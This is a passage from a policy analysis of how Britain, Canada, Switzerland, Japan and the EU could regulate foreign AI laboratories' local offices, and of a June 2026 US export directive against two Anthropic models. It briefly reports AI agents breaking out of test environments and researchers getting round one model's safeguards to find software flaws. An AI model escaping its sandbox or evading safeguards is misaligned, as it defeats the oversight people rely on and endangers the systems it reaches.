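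An order can also govern conduct abroad by British nationals and residents, British companies, and anyone carrying on business in the UK. That last group probably includes Google's American companies. Disobeying an order is a crime, and a company can face a penalty of up to £10 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For Alphabet, whose annual revenue is about $400 billion, the maximum would be around $20 billion. In practice, British officials could easily collect only from Alphabet's British assets.

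Companies can challenge an order by judicial review, which tests whether the minister acted lawfully. *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021* (Scott, 2026) describes these challenges as in effect a new category of national security litigation in the government's reports on secret hearings. If a developer sued, its own lawyers might therefore be unable to see some of the evidence.

Ministers use these powers sparingly. According to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and took no further action on 95.6 per cent of those it reviewed. It called in 60 deals. The law firm Bristows reports that officials found six of these through their own market monitoring, not through notifications. Ministers made nine final orders, eight of which allowed the deal to proceed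 with conditions.

American buyers featured in 23 per cent of the deals the UK government called in, compared with 30 per cent for Chinese buyers, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*. Louise Haigh took over the screening decisions in July 2026, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*. The RUSI commentary predicts that the new government's interest in sovereignty will affect which technologies it decides Britain must control, but doesn't identify them.

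### The Manchester order

Ministers first blocked a deal under the Act on 20 July 2022, when the business secretary prohibited a licence that the University of Manchester had agreed with Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. The licence would have let the company use the university's intellectual property in two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to develop, test, manufacture and sell products, according to the UK Government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022). The sensors process images on the chip itself, which makes them useful in fast-moving robots and drones and gives them possible military uses.

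Permission to use the university's know-how was enough to count as control of an asset, even though no company changed hands and the university would have kept its technology. Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) explains that the parties notified the deal voluntarily, without being obliged to.

In August 2025, ministers used the same power against a joint venture between Versarien, a British materials company, and a Chinese partner. *UK blocks transfer of graphene assets on national security grounds* (Fearns, Entwisle and Murdoch, 2025) describes a plan to transfer equipment and proprietary know-how about graphene, a very thin and strong form of carbon. The government later revoked its order (UK Government, *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc*, 2026).

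A licence to use a frontier model's weights or training methods could fall under the Act in the same way. But both cases involved an outside Chinese partner, so they provide little evidence of how ministers would treat an American developer moving its own technology between offices.

### A transfer inside Google

Suppose a British subsidiary of Google owns the rights in a model built in London and assigns them to a sister company in the United States. The model is an asset used in connection with British activities. The assignment looks like a trigger event because it gives the American company a right to use the model in ways it legally could not before, and the Act makes no general exception for companies with the same owner.

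If Google's parent company took the rights instead, it would have a better defence. It already controls the British subsidiary and could argue that it can do no more with the model than before. Google might also avoid a separate transfer if its internal contracts give the American company ownership as soon as London staff write the code. Ministers could try to treat each new model as a fresh acquisition, but they would then be reviewing the ordinary running of the business. Copying the weights to an American data centre would not by itself count as an acquisition, since copying a file does not necessarily give the company any new right.

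Google would not have to notify the government of the transfer, because it involves an asset. But if Google moved more than 25 per cent of the shares in a British AI subsidiary to a different holding company, it would probably need approval first, even though Alphabet would remain the ultimate owner.

The government plans to relax that requirement through an exemption. Travers Smith, a law firm, expects it to cover only "certain" internal reorganisations, and Cripps' *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think* warns that companies may still have to assess the security risk of each one. Macfarlanes' *What's Caught And What's Not?* (2026) found no update on the exemption in the government's March announcement, and in July the Cabinet Office still described it as planned. The exemption would remove a duty to notify, so it would make little difference to the hypothetical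 transfer of model rights, which never carried that duty.

The transfer is probably reviewable, but ministers would struggle to justify an order. They would have to show that the transfer itself created a security risk, even though the same American group had always controlled the model and its Californian staff had perhaps helped to build it. Their best argument would be that Britain was losing assured access to an important capability. RUSI's commentary lists this among the recurring concerns in past cases, including a 2025 order that required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to keep manufacturing in and supplying from the UK. That deal brought in a new owner, so the risk was much easier to link to it.

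### Why existing ownership escapes review

The Oxford Nanoscience order shows the kind of condition ministers might have attached to approval of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind under today's law. They could have required a certain amount of research, or the laboratory's leadership, to stay in London. Such an order would have been much stronger than the takeover promises companies have made to British governments in the past, because breaking it would have been a crime.

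The Act allows conditions only on a transaction. Alphabet can dismiss staff, cut the London budget or move future work to California without anyone acquiring a company or an asset. Researchers who move there take a great deal of knowledge with them, but under the Act an employer does not acquire an employee's expertise by relocating her.

The London leases of OpenAI and Anthropic are technically asset acquisitions, because the Act counts land as an asset. Ministers could review a lease if, for example, the building overlooked a sensitive site. But the risk would have to come from control of the premises, so they could hardly use an office lease to regulate how the tenant trains its models.

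If another company bought Anthropic, the deal might need the British government's approval even if both companies had their headquarters in California. The government could then demand conditions for the London office. But other governments would also review the sale, and the companies could offer to close or sell the British business to get the rest of the deal approved.

### TikTok's offices in Canada

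Canadian ministers can also screen an office that a foreign company opens for itself, because the Investment Canada Act lets them review a foreign investor's decision to establish a new business in the country as well as its purchase of an existing one.

On 6 November 2024, after such a review, Canada ordered TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, to wind up its Canadian business, according to the Government of Canada's *National security decisions*. The order applied to TikTok's offices but not its app, so Canadians could still watch and post videos, BetaKit's *Court allows TikTok to continue operating in Canada, for now* reports. If the order had taken effect, Canada would have lost the local staff and premises through which it could most easily enforce its laws against the company, and any risk from the app would have remained.

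TikTok challenged Ottawa's shutdown order in court, and in January 2026 a Federal Court judge set the order aside. The government had asked for this, although early reports made it sound like a government defeat. meadowlakeNOW's *Federal government asked court to set aside Ottawa’s shutdown order* (2026) describes a joint request under an agreement that also provided for a new security review. As Geist (2026) stresses, the court never examined the substance of the dispute.

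On 9 March 2026 the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, allowed TikTok Canada to continue operating under new legally binding undertakings (Government of Canada, *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review*, 2026). Ottawa had first ordered the company to leave, then bargained over how it could stay. The threat of closure may have helped the government obtain the undertakings, but the company also had some leverage. After the court's decision, TikTok pointed to millions of dollars of investment and "hundreds of local jobs".

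An AI developer with a Canadian laboratory could make the same case, and would probably have more political support if it were American. Time limits also make it unlikely that Canada could now review the 2017 opening of Google's Toronto group, though a new investment might qualify. Canada has carried such orders through in other cases. In June 2025 it told Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, to shut down all its operations in Canada.

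### Screening in Switzerland and Japan

Swiss ministers will have far less power over American developers, because Switzerland's new Investment Screening Act does not cover private foreign investors (Homburger, *Switzerland Introduces a Targeted FDI Regime*). The Act applies only to takeovers in especially critical sectors by investors under the control of a foreign state. Parliament adopted it on 19 December 2025, and SECO, part of the Swiss economic affairs ministry, expects it to take effect in 2027 (*Investment Screening*).

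Switzerland deliberately left private buyers out of its investment screening law. Walder Wyss' *Switzerland introduces investment screening (FDI)* (2025) reports a heated debate over whether to include them. It also says the law can apply to the purchase of a foreign group with a Swiss subsidiary. If a sovereign wealth fund took control of Anthropic, Switzerland could perhaps review the Zurich office, provided that the office's work fell within a listed sector. It could not do so if Google or Microsoft bought Anthropic, because both are private buyers.

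Japan screens private foreign investors under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In designated sectors, which include much of the software industry, they must generally notify the government before buying 1 per cent of a listed company or any shares in an unlisted one. Investors who stay out of management can be exempt. Opening a branch can also require notification. The government may recommend changes and then order the investor to alter or abandon the plan, but formal orders are very rare. In the best-known case, in 2008, Japan stopped a British fund from raising its stake in the electricity company J-Power.

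| Host state | Review of private foreign buyers | Review of a newly opened office |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Only through a lease or other asset |
| Canada | Yes | Yes, as a new Canadian business |
| Switzerland | No; state-controlled buyers only, from 2027 | No |
| Japan | Yes, in designated sectors | Yes, in designated sectors |

### Exporting technology by email

Export control could cover some activity that investment screening misses, because it applies each time a controlled item leaves the country, whoever owns it. Britain requires a licence to export listed military and "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The lists include software and "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed product.

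Export controls cover electronic transfers as well as physical goods. A London engineer who emails a controlled design to a colleague in California exports it, and she may also export it by giving that colleague access to a file on a British server. Companies need no licence for information already in the public domain or for basic scientific research, but a developer's unpublished work on a commercial model would seldom qualify for either exception.

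None of the four host states appears to name the weights of general-purpose AI models on its export control list. These lists draw heavily on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on controls for arms and dual-use technology. It covers some advanced chips, for example, and software specially designed to create or control hacking tools. A model that finds security flaws might be extremely useful to a hacker without being "specially designed" for hacking. A model trained specifically to guide missiles would be much easier to classify.

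Governments can also control unlisted items based on their intended use. A British exporter needs a licence if it knows, or the government has told it, that an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Similar rules cover certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Ministers could use these powers to stop a developer from sending model weights to a suspected weapons programme, but the powers don't cover an ordinary transfer to Google's headquarters.

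To control what a London laboratory sends to its American parent, British ministers would have to add model weights to the export control list, keep them out of the general licence for the United States and decide which transfers to refuse. That licence already lets exporters send many dual-use items there without applying each time. Canada would face a similar choice, because it exempts much of its dual-use trade with the United States from permits.

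The effect of export controls would depend on where the model was stored. If an American company trained a model in the United States, the weights might never enter Britain, and London staff could work on them remotely. The code and test results they sent back would still leave Britain. Requiring a licence for each contribution could stop a joint project within days and would give the parent company a strong reason to take London staff off the project or ask them to move.

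### Sharing technology with a foreign colleague

A Chinese and a British engineer at the same London company can normally discuss controlled technology without an export licence, because nothing leaves the country. The main British exception is that a person who knows the information will contribute to a weapons of mass destruction programme abroad may need a licence even to share it in person within the UK.

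Japan goes further by treating the release of controlled technology to certain people inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. The rule first covered people whom Japan classes as non-residents, such as a foreign visitor who has been there for less than six months and doesn't work for a Japanese employer. Since May 2022 it has also covered residents under strong foreign influence, including those who work under contract for a foreign government or company, receive a large part of their income from a foreign government, or act on a foreign government's instructions.

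The Japanese test depends on a person's ties, so even a Japanese citizen can fall within it. The rules make an exception for many companies in the same group, so employment by a parent company abroad does not necessarily bring in everyone at an American developer's Tokyo office. The duty also applies only to listed technology. Japan does not currently list model weights, so an engineer in Tokyo can generally discuss them with any colleague.

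### Visas, vetting and espionage

The host state's most routine security power over a laboratory is immigration control. A researcher from India or China needs a Home Office visa to work at a developer's London laboratory. For sensitive research subjects, applicants of some nationalities also need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, through which officials check whether the work could help foreign weapons programmes. Ministers could slow a laboratory's recruitment considerably by tightening these rules, but the developer could employ the same people in another country.

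Security vetting gives the state less control. British officials vet people who need access to government secrets, and can bar a company from classified projects if it lacks cleared staff. But no general law requires researchers to hold a security clearance before handling the weights of a commercial model, so each developer decides who gets access and what checks to make.

The National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without authority, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A DeepMind employee who secretly copied weights for a foreign intelligence service could be prosecuted in London. The offence can cover conduct abroad if the secret belongs to a British person or company, so a developer's protection could depend on which of its subsidiaries owns the secret.

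The United States also counts as a foreign power under the Act. But Britain cannot use the Act to stop Google from sharing its own technology with the Pentagon, because the Act protects the developer's control over its secrets and Google can authorise the disclosure.

### What nationalisation would obtain

The most drastic option Ian Hogarth raised in 2018 was for the British government to buy DeepMind back from Google. If Google refused to sell, the government would need an Act of Parliament, because no existing law lets ministers nationalise an AI company at will. Parliament can legislate in a single day, as it did in April 2025 with the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, after the Chinese owner of British Steel threatened to close its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. That Act let ministers direct how the company used its plant, while the owner kept its shares. Parliament could pass a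 similar law for an AI laboratory, so that the government would not have to buy it.

If the state took the shares, it would normally have to pay. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, including companies' property. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), former owners of nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies complained that Britain had paid them too little. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them, holding that compensation should be reasonably related to an asset's value but could be less than the full market price. International law gives foreign owners some further protection, and the US government has long demanded prompt and full payment when other states seize American property.

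The price of a British subsidiary might be surprisingly low. At an illustrative ten times its 2025 profit after tax, OpenAI UK would be worth about £200m. A valuer who assumed that OpenAI would stop buying the subsidiary's services after nationalisation might arrive at a lower figure.

For that money the state would acquire office leases, equipment, local records and any intellectual property that the subsidiary had not yet passed to its parent. It would also become the staff's employer, but they could resign, and British law forbids courts to order an employee to work. Keeping them would be expensive, since OpenAI UK's staff cost roughly £250m in 2025, an average of £2.3m each. Some of that was presumably paid in shares in the American company, which ministers could not offer.

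If the UK nationalised a London laboratory whose model weights and computing power were abroad, the parent company would keep both and could cancel the staff's access before Parliament finished voting. A steelworks is different because the blast furnaces stay in Scunthorpe whoever owns them. The nationalised laboratory might have several hundred talented researchers but no frontier model for them to work on, so the government would have to supply computing power and pay them to train another one.

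Buying DeepMind would give the state much more than buying OpenAI UK, because DeepMind has a larger staff and a longer history of research in London. Even so, the state would be buying a chance to rebuild with whichever researchers chose to stay. Other developers would have to consider whether their London offices might be next.

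## Rules on the research itself

A government can regulate a laboratory's work without owning the laboratory. The UK Parliament could pass a law on how researchers in London train and test AI models, much as it already regulates experiments on animals. The UK, Canada, Japan and Switzerland have not passed such a law, and most of their existing rules concern what people do with a finished model.

### Binding rules in twenty jurisdictions

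The broadest evidence on how rare such laws are comes from the survey by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the statutes, regulations, official guidance, strategies and draft laws of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. They sorted the provisions into four areas:

- assessing risks to whole sectors or societies;
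- evaluating models and checking claims about them;
- banning particular uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

Researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Evaluation is the area closest to research, because developers test models while they build them, but only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation, or about 4 per cent, are binding. Just two of the six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law of 2025, apply to the company that built the model.

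The Korean article conflicts with the main finding in Schwab and colleagues' abstract, that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. They may have discounted it because it applies to "AI business operators" in general, including companies that only deploy models. Whether or not Korea counts as an exception, they found no such duty in the UK, Canada, Japan or Switzerland.

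The survey is a working paper, still open for comments. Its numbers need some care because counting provisions can make a long guidance document look more important than a short statute. The framework draws partly on the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. The researchers left out defence and national security rules, court judgments and companies' voluntary commitments, and they recorded what each text requires without checking compliance. They relied on AI-assisted translation for German and Korean texts. They could have missed a rule, but a binding duty on frontier developers in Britain or Canada would be hard to overlook.

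### Canada, Japan and Switzerland

Canada came closest to a general AI law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. In its 2026 strategy, "AI for All", the government promises to expand the national AI safety institute but places no duty on developers. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that a general AI law was unlikely because the government's priority is commercial growth. The expert also had a low opinion of Canada's voluntary code, which the main frontier developers have not signed.

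None of the 25 Japanese provisions in the survey is in binding law. However, an expert in Japan said that companies there understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", so legal form may be a poor guide to how they behave. The government also has power as a customer, and a 2026 guideline requires companies that sell it generative AI to pass checks before release and after a major update. The Tokyo offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are mainly commercial, have good reason to comply, although engineers in other countries would have to make most of the changes to a model.

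The survey includes only one Swiss document, which contains a prohibition and nothing on evaluation. Experts attributed this to Swiss reliance on the AI Act, which already applies to any company selling in the EU. In February 2025 the Swiss government promised a draft law by the end of 2026 to implement the Council of Europe's AI treaty. That law may not affect Anthropic's Zurich team much, since Schwab and colleagues found that the treaty addresses AI systems in general and creates no duty specific to general-purpose models.

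### The missing British bill

Schwab and colleagues count twelve binding British provisions, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, and AISI's testing remains voluntary.

In the July 2024 King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, ministers promised to go further and seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". That wording covers the research itself. They first planned a narrow bill that would have made companies submit their models to AISI for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. They postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, and promised a broader bill instead. By spring 2026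 there was still neither a bill nor a consultation, as Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King’s Speech* complained.

Ministers have talked about AI much more since September 2026, but they have not introduced a frontier AI bill. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments or reached real computer systems. He responded with £115 million for biosecurity and incident response, more security guidance, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly regulates essential services such as hospitals and power companies.

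In a speech on 12 October he said "We will legislate wherever necessary", and the government promised to look at how organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that this would come through amendments to the cyber bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She pointed out that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as a hospital, and not to the company whose model caused it.

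Andy Burnham took a stronger tone on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and four principles for Britain's G20 presidency next year. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, which would amount to an evaluation duty if Parliament made it law. But the domestic bill he promised to pass was again the cyber bill, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and he offered AISI's testing to companies as a service. Narayan said in the summer that ministers would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*), but neither man has said what would show that those arrangements had stopped working.

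### Options for a British law

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the current approach to the 2021 national AI strategy, which kept the policy of letting existing regulators deal with AI where people use it. The strategy also committed the government to reviewing two alternatives: removing some existing rules, and creating new ones across all sectors. The government acknowledged there that regulators could contradict each other or impose overlapping burdens under the current approach.

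The larger gap for a research site is that existing regulators usually have nothing to regulate until someone uses the model. The financial regulator can act when a bank installs a model, but it has no role while a team in King's Cross is building it. Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI therefore propose a new regulator, "flexible" and "principles-based", to oversee the most advanced AI development. Under a principles-based law, Parliament typically sets the aim, such as keeping dangerous capabilities under control, and lets the regulator decide what counts as adequate. Such a law would not go out of date each time training methods changed, but companies would be less certain what they had to do, and the regulator would need staff who understood frontier research well enough to judge it.

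Ritchie and colleagues see limits to what Britain could achieve alone, because it lacks the US's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power over a large market. This is a reason to expect that a British regulator would struggle to change a model built in California, but it is a weaker objection to regulating what people do in London.

A much more drastic option is a ban. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of "artificial superintelligence". The definition covers systems able to seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Researchers could not easily know in advance whether a model would meet this definition. In practice, the bill would probably affect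 laboratories through another provision, which would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system. Depending on what ministers listed, these might include large training runs or particular lines of research.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbench bills rarely become law without government support, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

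Sobel had earlier proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems in Britain. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment that would have required data centre operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, with a right to challenge a shutdown in the High Court. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking models in the UK would not stop anyone developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)). That argument is fair for models running on foreign computers, which would include most of what London's researchers build. It would not apply to a frontier model trained in Britain, but there may be few of those after OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data centre project.

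### The AI Act and a laboratory in Paris or Munich

The EU has the strictest rules on general-purpose models, but it largely exempts research. Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exclusions. The first covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The second is more useful to a company because it covers research, testing and development on any system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The second exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

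If a company trained a very large model at a laboratory in Munich, studied it for six months and then deleted it, the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models would normally not apply, however dangerous the model was. If the company instead sold access to the model in the EU, it would have to evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission could fine it for breaching these duties, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher.

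Some of those duties apply before a model is released. A company that plans to release a model must document how it was trained and consider risks from development as well as use. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for computing power, which could happen during training. A developer could avoid many of these duties by keeping a model for internal use. Under the Act's introductory text, a model used only for internal processes appears not to be on the market, provided that those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect anyone's rights. A powerful model used only to help researchers design its successor might meet those conditions.

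All of this would be the same if the company trained the model in San Francisco, because the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A laboratory in Paris does, however, give French and European officials local premises and staff through which to enforce the rules.

There is also disagreement about how much such market rules change the research. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. They also cite a reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the reply is right, a company that follows the code to sell in France also changes what its engineers do in California and London.

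France and Germany would find it hard to add research rules of their own. The Act's introductory text says that member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act allows it. France could argue that the Act excludes research and so leaves it to national law, but no court has settled the point. The British Parliament has not faced this obstacle since Brexit, so it is freer than the French parliament to regulate a laboratory in its own country.

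### Getty Images and training abroad

*Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) shows what can happen when a national law covers building a model but the model is built elsewhere. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, a London company, in the High Court over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs for training.

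British copyright law restricts copying in the UK. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. Stability had used Amazon's computers in the United States. Stability's headquarters made the company easy to sue in London but did not bring the training under British copyright law.

Getty then had to rely on the finished model. British law also prohibits importing an "infringing copy", which can include a copy made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that this rule could cover something intangible, such as software. But she held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow claim about its trade marks, which had appeared as watermarks on some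 early images. It later obtained permission to appeal on the copyright point. A week after the judgment, a court in Munich took a different view in *GEMA v OpenAI*, holding that a model able to reproduce song lyrics contained copies of them.

The result in Getty's case came from how Parliament wrote the copyright statute. A different statute could apply to training abroad, as the Bribery Act applies to bribes paid abroad. The EU has attempted something similar in the AI Act, which requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. According to the Act's introductory text, this requirement should apply wherever the training took place.

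Japan has used copyright law to make model-building easier. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets companies copy works for data analysis without permission, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The equivalent British exception covers only non-commercial research. A developer could therefore train a commercial model in Japan on material for which it would need licences in Britain. The benefit depends on where the copying happens, so a researcher in London who uses computers in Japan may gain much more from the Japanese exception than one in Tokyo who uses computers in Texas.

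### Animal research as a model for licensing

Britain already licenses research on animals. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers experiments on living non-human vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. It applies when a procedure may cause an animal at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. The place, the project and the person carrying out the procedure each need a licence from the Home Office. Inspectors can visit the laboratory, and anyone who carries out procedures without the necessary licences can go to prison for up to two years.

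Rules on AI research would first need a measurable trigger. The obvious candidate is the amount of computation used in training, because a company has to plan it in advance and an inspector can check it. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Schwab and colleagues point out that Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and comes with two further conditions, so some models fall under only the European rule. Either threshold would miss much of the work at a research site. For example, the team in Zurich that appears to work on Claude's post-training could give a model dangerous skills with far less computation than the original training took.

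The licence for the place would cover offices where staff can start large training runs or access model weights, and data centres that store the weights. Its conditions could include security standards, records of who used which model, and a named manager answerable to inspectors. An animal laboratory must similarly name people responsible for the animals' care, including a vet.

A project licence would cover a programme of work, such as training the next version of Gemini. For animal research, the Home Office weighs the expected harm against the expected benefit and sets a limit on how much an animal may suffer, and the scientist must report any breach. An AI regulator could ask what a developer expected the model to be able to do, which tests it would run during training and what results would make it stop. The answers would be much less reliable than in animal research, where vets have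 long experience of what a procedure does. Time would also be a problem, because the Home Office normally has 40 working days to decide on a complete project application, and an AI team may change its plans several times in that period.

A researcher would need the personal licence to start large runs, change a model's safety training or copy its weights. She would need training and could lose the licence for misconduct. The licence would also give her some protection from her employer, because a manager could not lawfully order her to exceed its terms and she would be obeying the law if she refused. The organisers at DeepMind want a right to refuse military work. The licence would provide that right only if its terms excluded military work, but it would create a similar right to refuse work that breached safety conditions.

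### A London researcher and an American data centre

In an animal laboratory, the scientist, the animal and the procedure are normally in the same room, but a frontier training run may have its researchers in London, its computers in Iowa and its project leader in California. For example, a DeepMind researcher at King's Cross could type a command that starts a large run on Google's American machines.

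| Licence | What it covers in animal research | What it could cover in AI | Effect on the run in America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The laboratory | Offices with access to models, and data centres | Covers the London office; inspectors cannot enter the data centre |
| Project | A programme of experiments | A planned model or training run | Binds the London team; colleagues in California need no licence |
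| Person | The scientist who carries out the procedure | The researcher who starts the run | Applies fully while she works in London |

The personal licence is the most enforceable of these rules, because the researcher is in Britain and a court can punish her. It is also the easiest to avoid, since she could ask a colleague in Mountain View to type the same command. Burnham warned in November that AI development might soon involve few humans or none, in which case a personal licence would apply to hardly anyone.

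Moving the computers to Britain would fix the problem with licensing the site, but large training runs need many chips. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in training, would need about 2.9 million days to complete 10²⁶ operations. At that speed, the 8,000 chips first planned for Stargate UK would take about a year, and 30,000 would take just over three months. Newer chips are faster, but a company with much larger clusters in America would have little reason to run its biggest jobs in Britain.

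Parliament could instead forbid anyone in Britain to help with an unlicensed training run anywhere in the world. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 is a precedent, since it makes it a crime for British people and companies to help foreigners develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons abroad. Such a ban on helping with training runs would stop the researcher from passing the command to California. It would also cover the London engineer who prepares data for Gemini or fixes a bug in its code, so Google would have to license the whole American project in Britain or take its London staff off it.

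A British university can likewise avoid Britain's animal research rules by paying for experiments in a country with weaker ones. The main British research funders therefore expect work they support abroad to meet British welfare standards. But frontier developers take very little British public money. The research tax credit that OpenAI's British subsidiary receives is tiny compared with its turnover, so the threat of losing it would not persuade the parent company to open a training run to inspection.

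Medicines regulation offers a stronger method. British inspectors visit drug factories in other countries, and the owners let them in because they want to sell to British patients. The licence for a London AI office could similarly allow staff to work only with data centres whose owners admit British inspectors or hand over their records. Google would then have to decide whether its London researchers' work was worth meeting that condition.

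## How US law reaches the same staff and models

A British licence could limit what a London researcher does with an American model, but the US government can stop her from using it at all. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in San Francisco.

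### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A report from Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities, prompted the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the technique narrow and says that other public models could find the same flaws.

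The letter, signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. In US export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. The term also covers companies incorporated abroad, so it included Anthropic's British subsidiary.

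The letter arrived at 5:21pm in Washington, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls had lasted 18 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out what Anthropic promised in return:

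- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on standards for current and future releases;
- to report malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and offered the government computing power for joint research and access to new models before their release. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The detailed terms of those commitments are not public.

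### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An expert quoted in teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said the department had never used that power before. The second comes from a regulation that lets officials privately tell a company it needs a licence if an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

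Commerce regularly sends these "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner in the world. But the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the government's legal framework was plausible, at least on its face.

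The order's most doubtful assumption is that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that remote access to software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a very large number of those answers, a technique called distillation.

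An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so a court may never decide the question. Four House members, two from each party, also asked whether Commerce had skipped a public notice procedure that the 2018 Act requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

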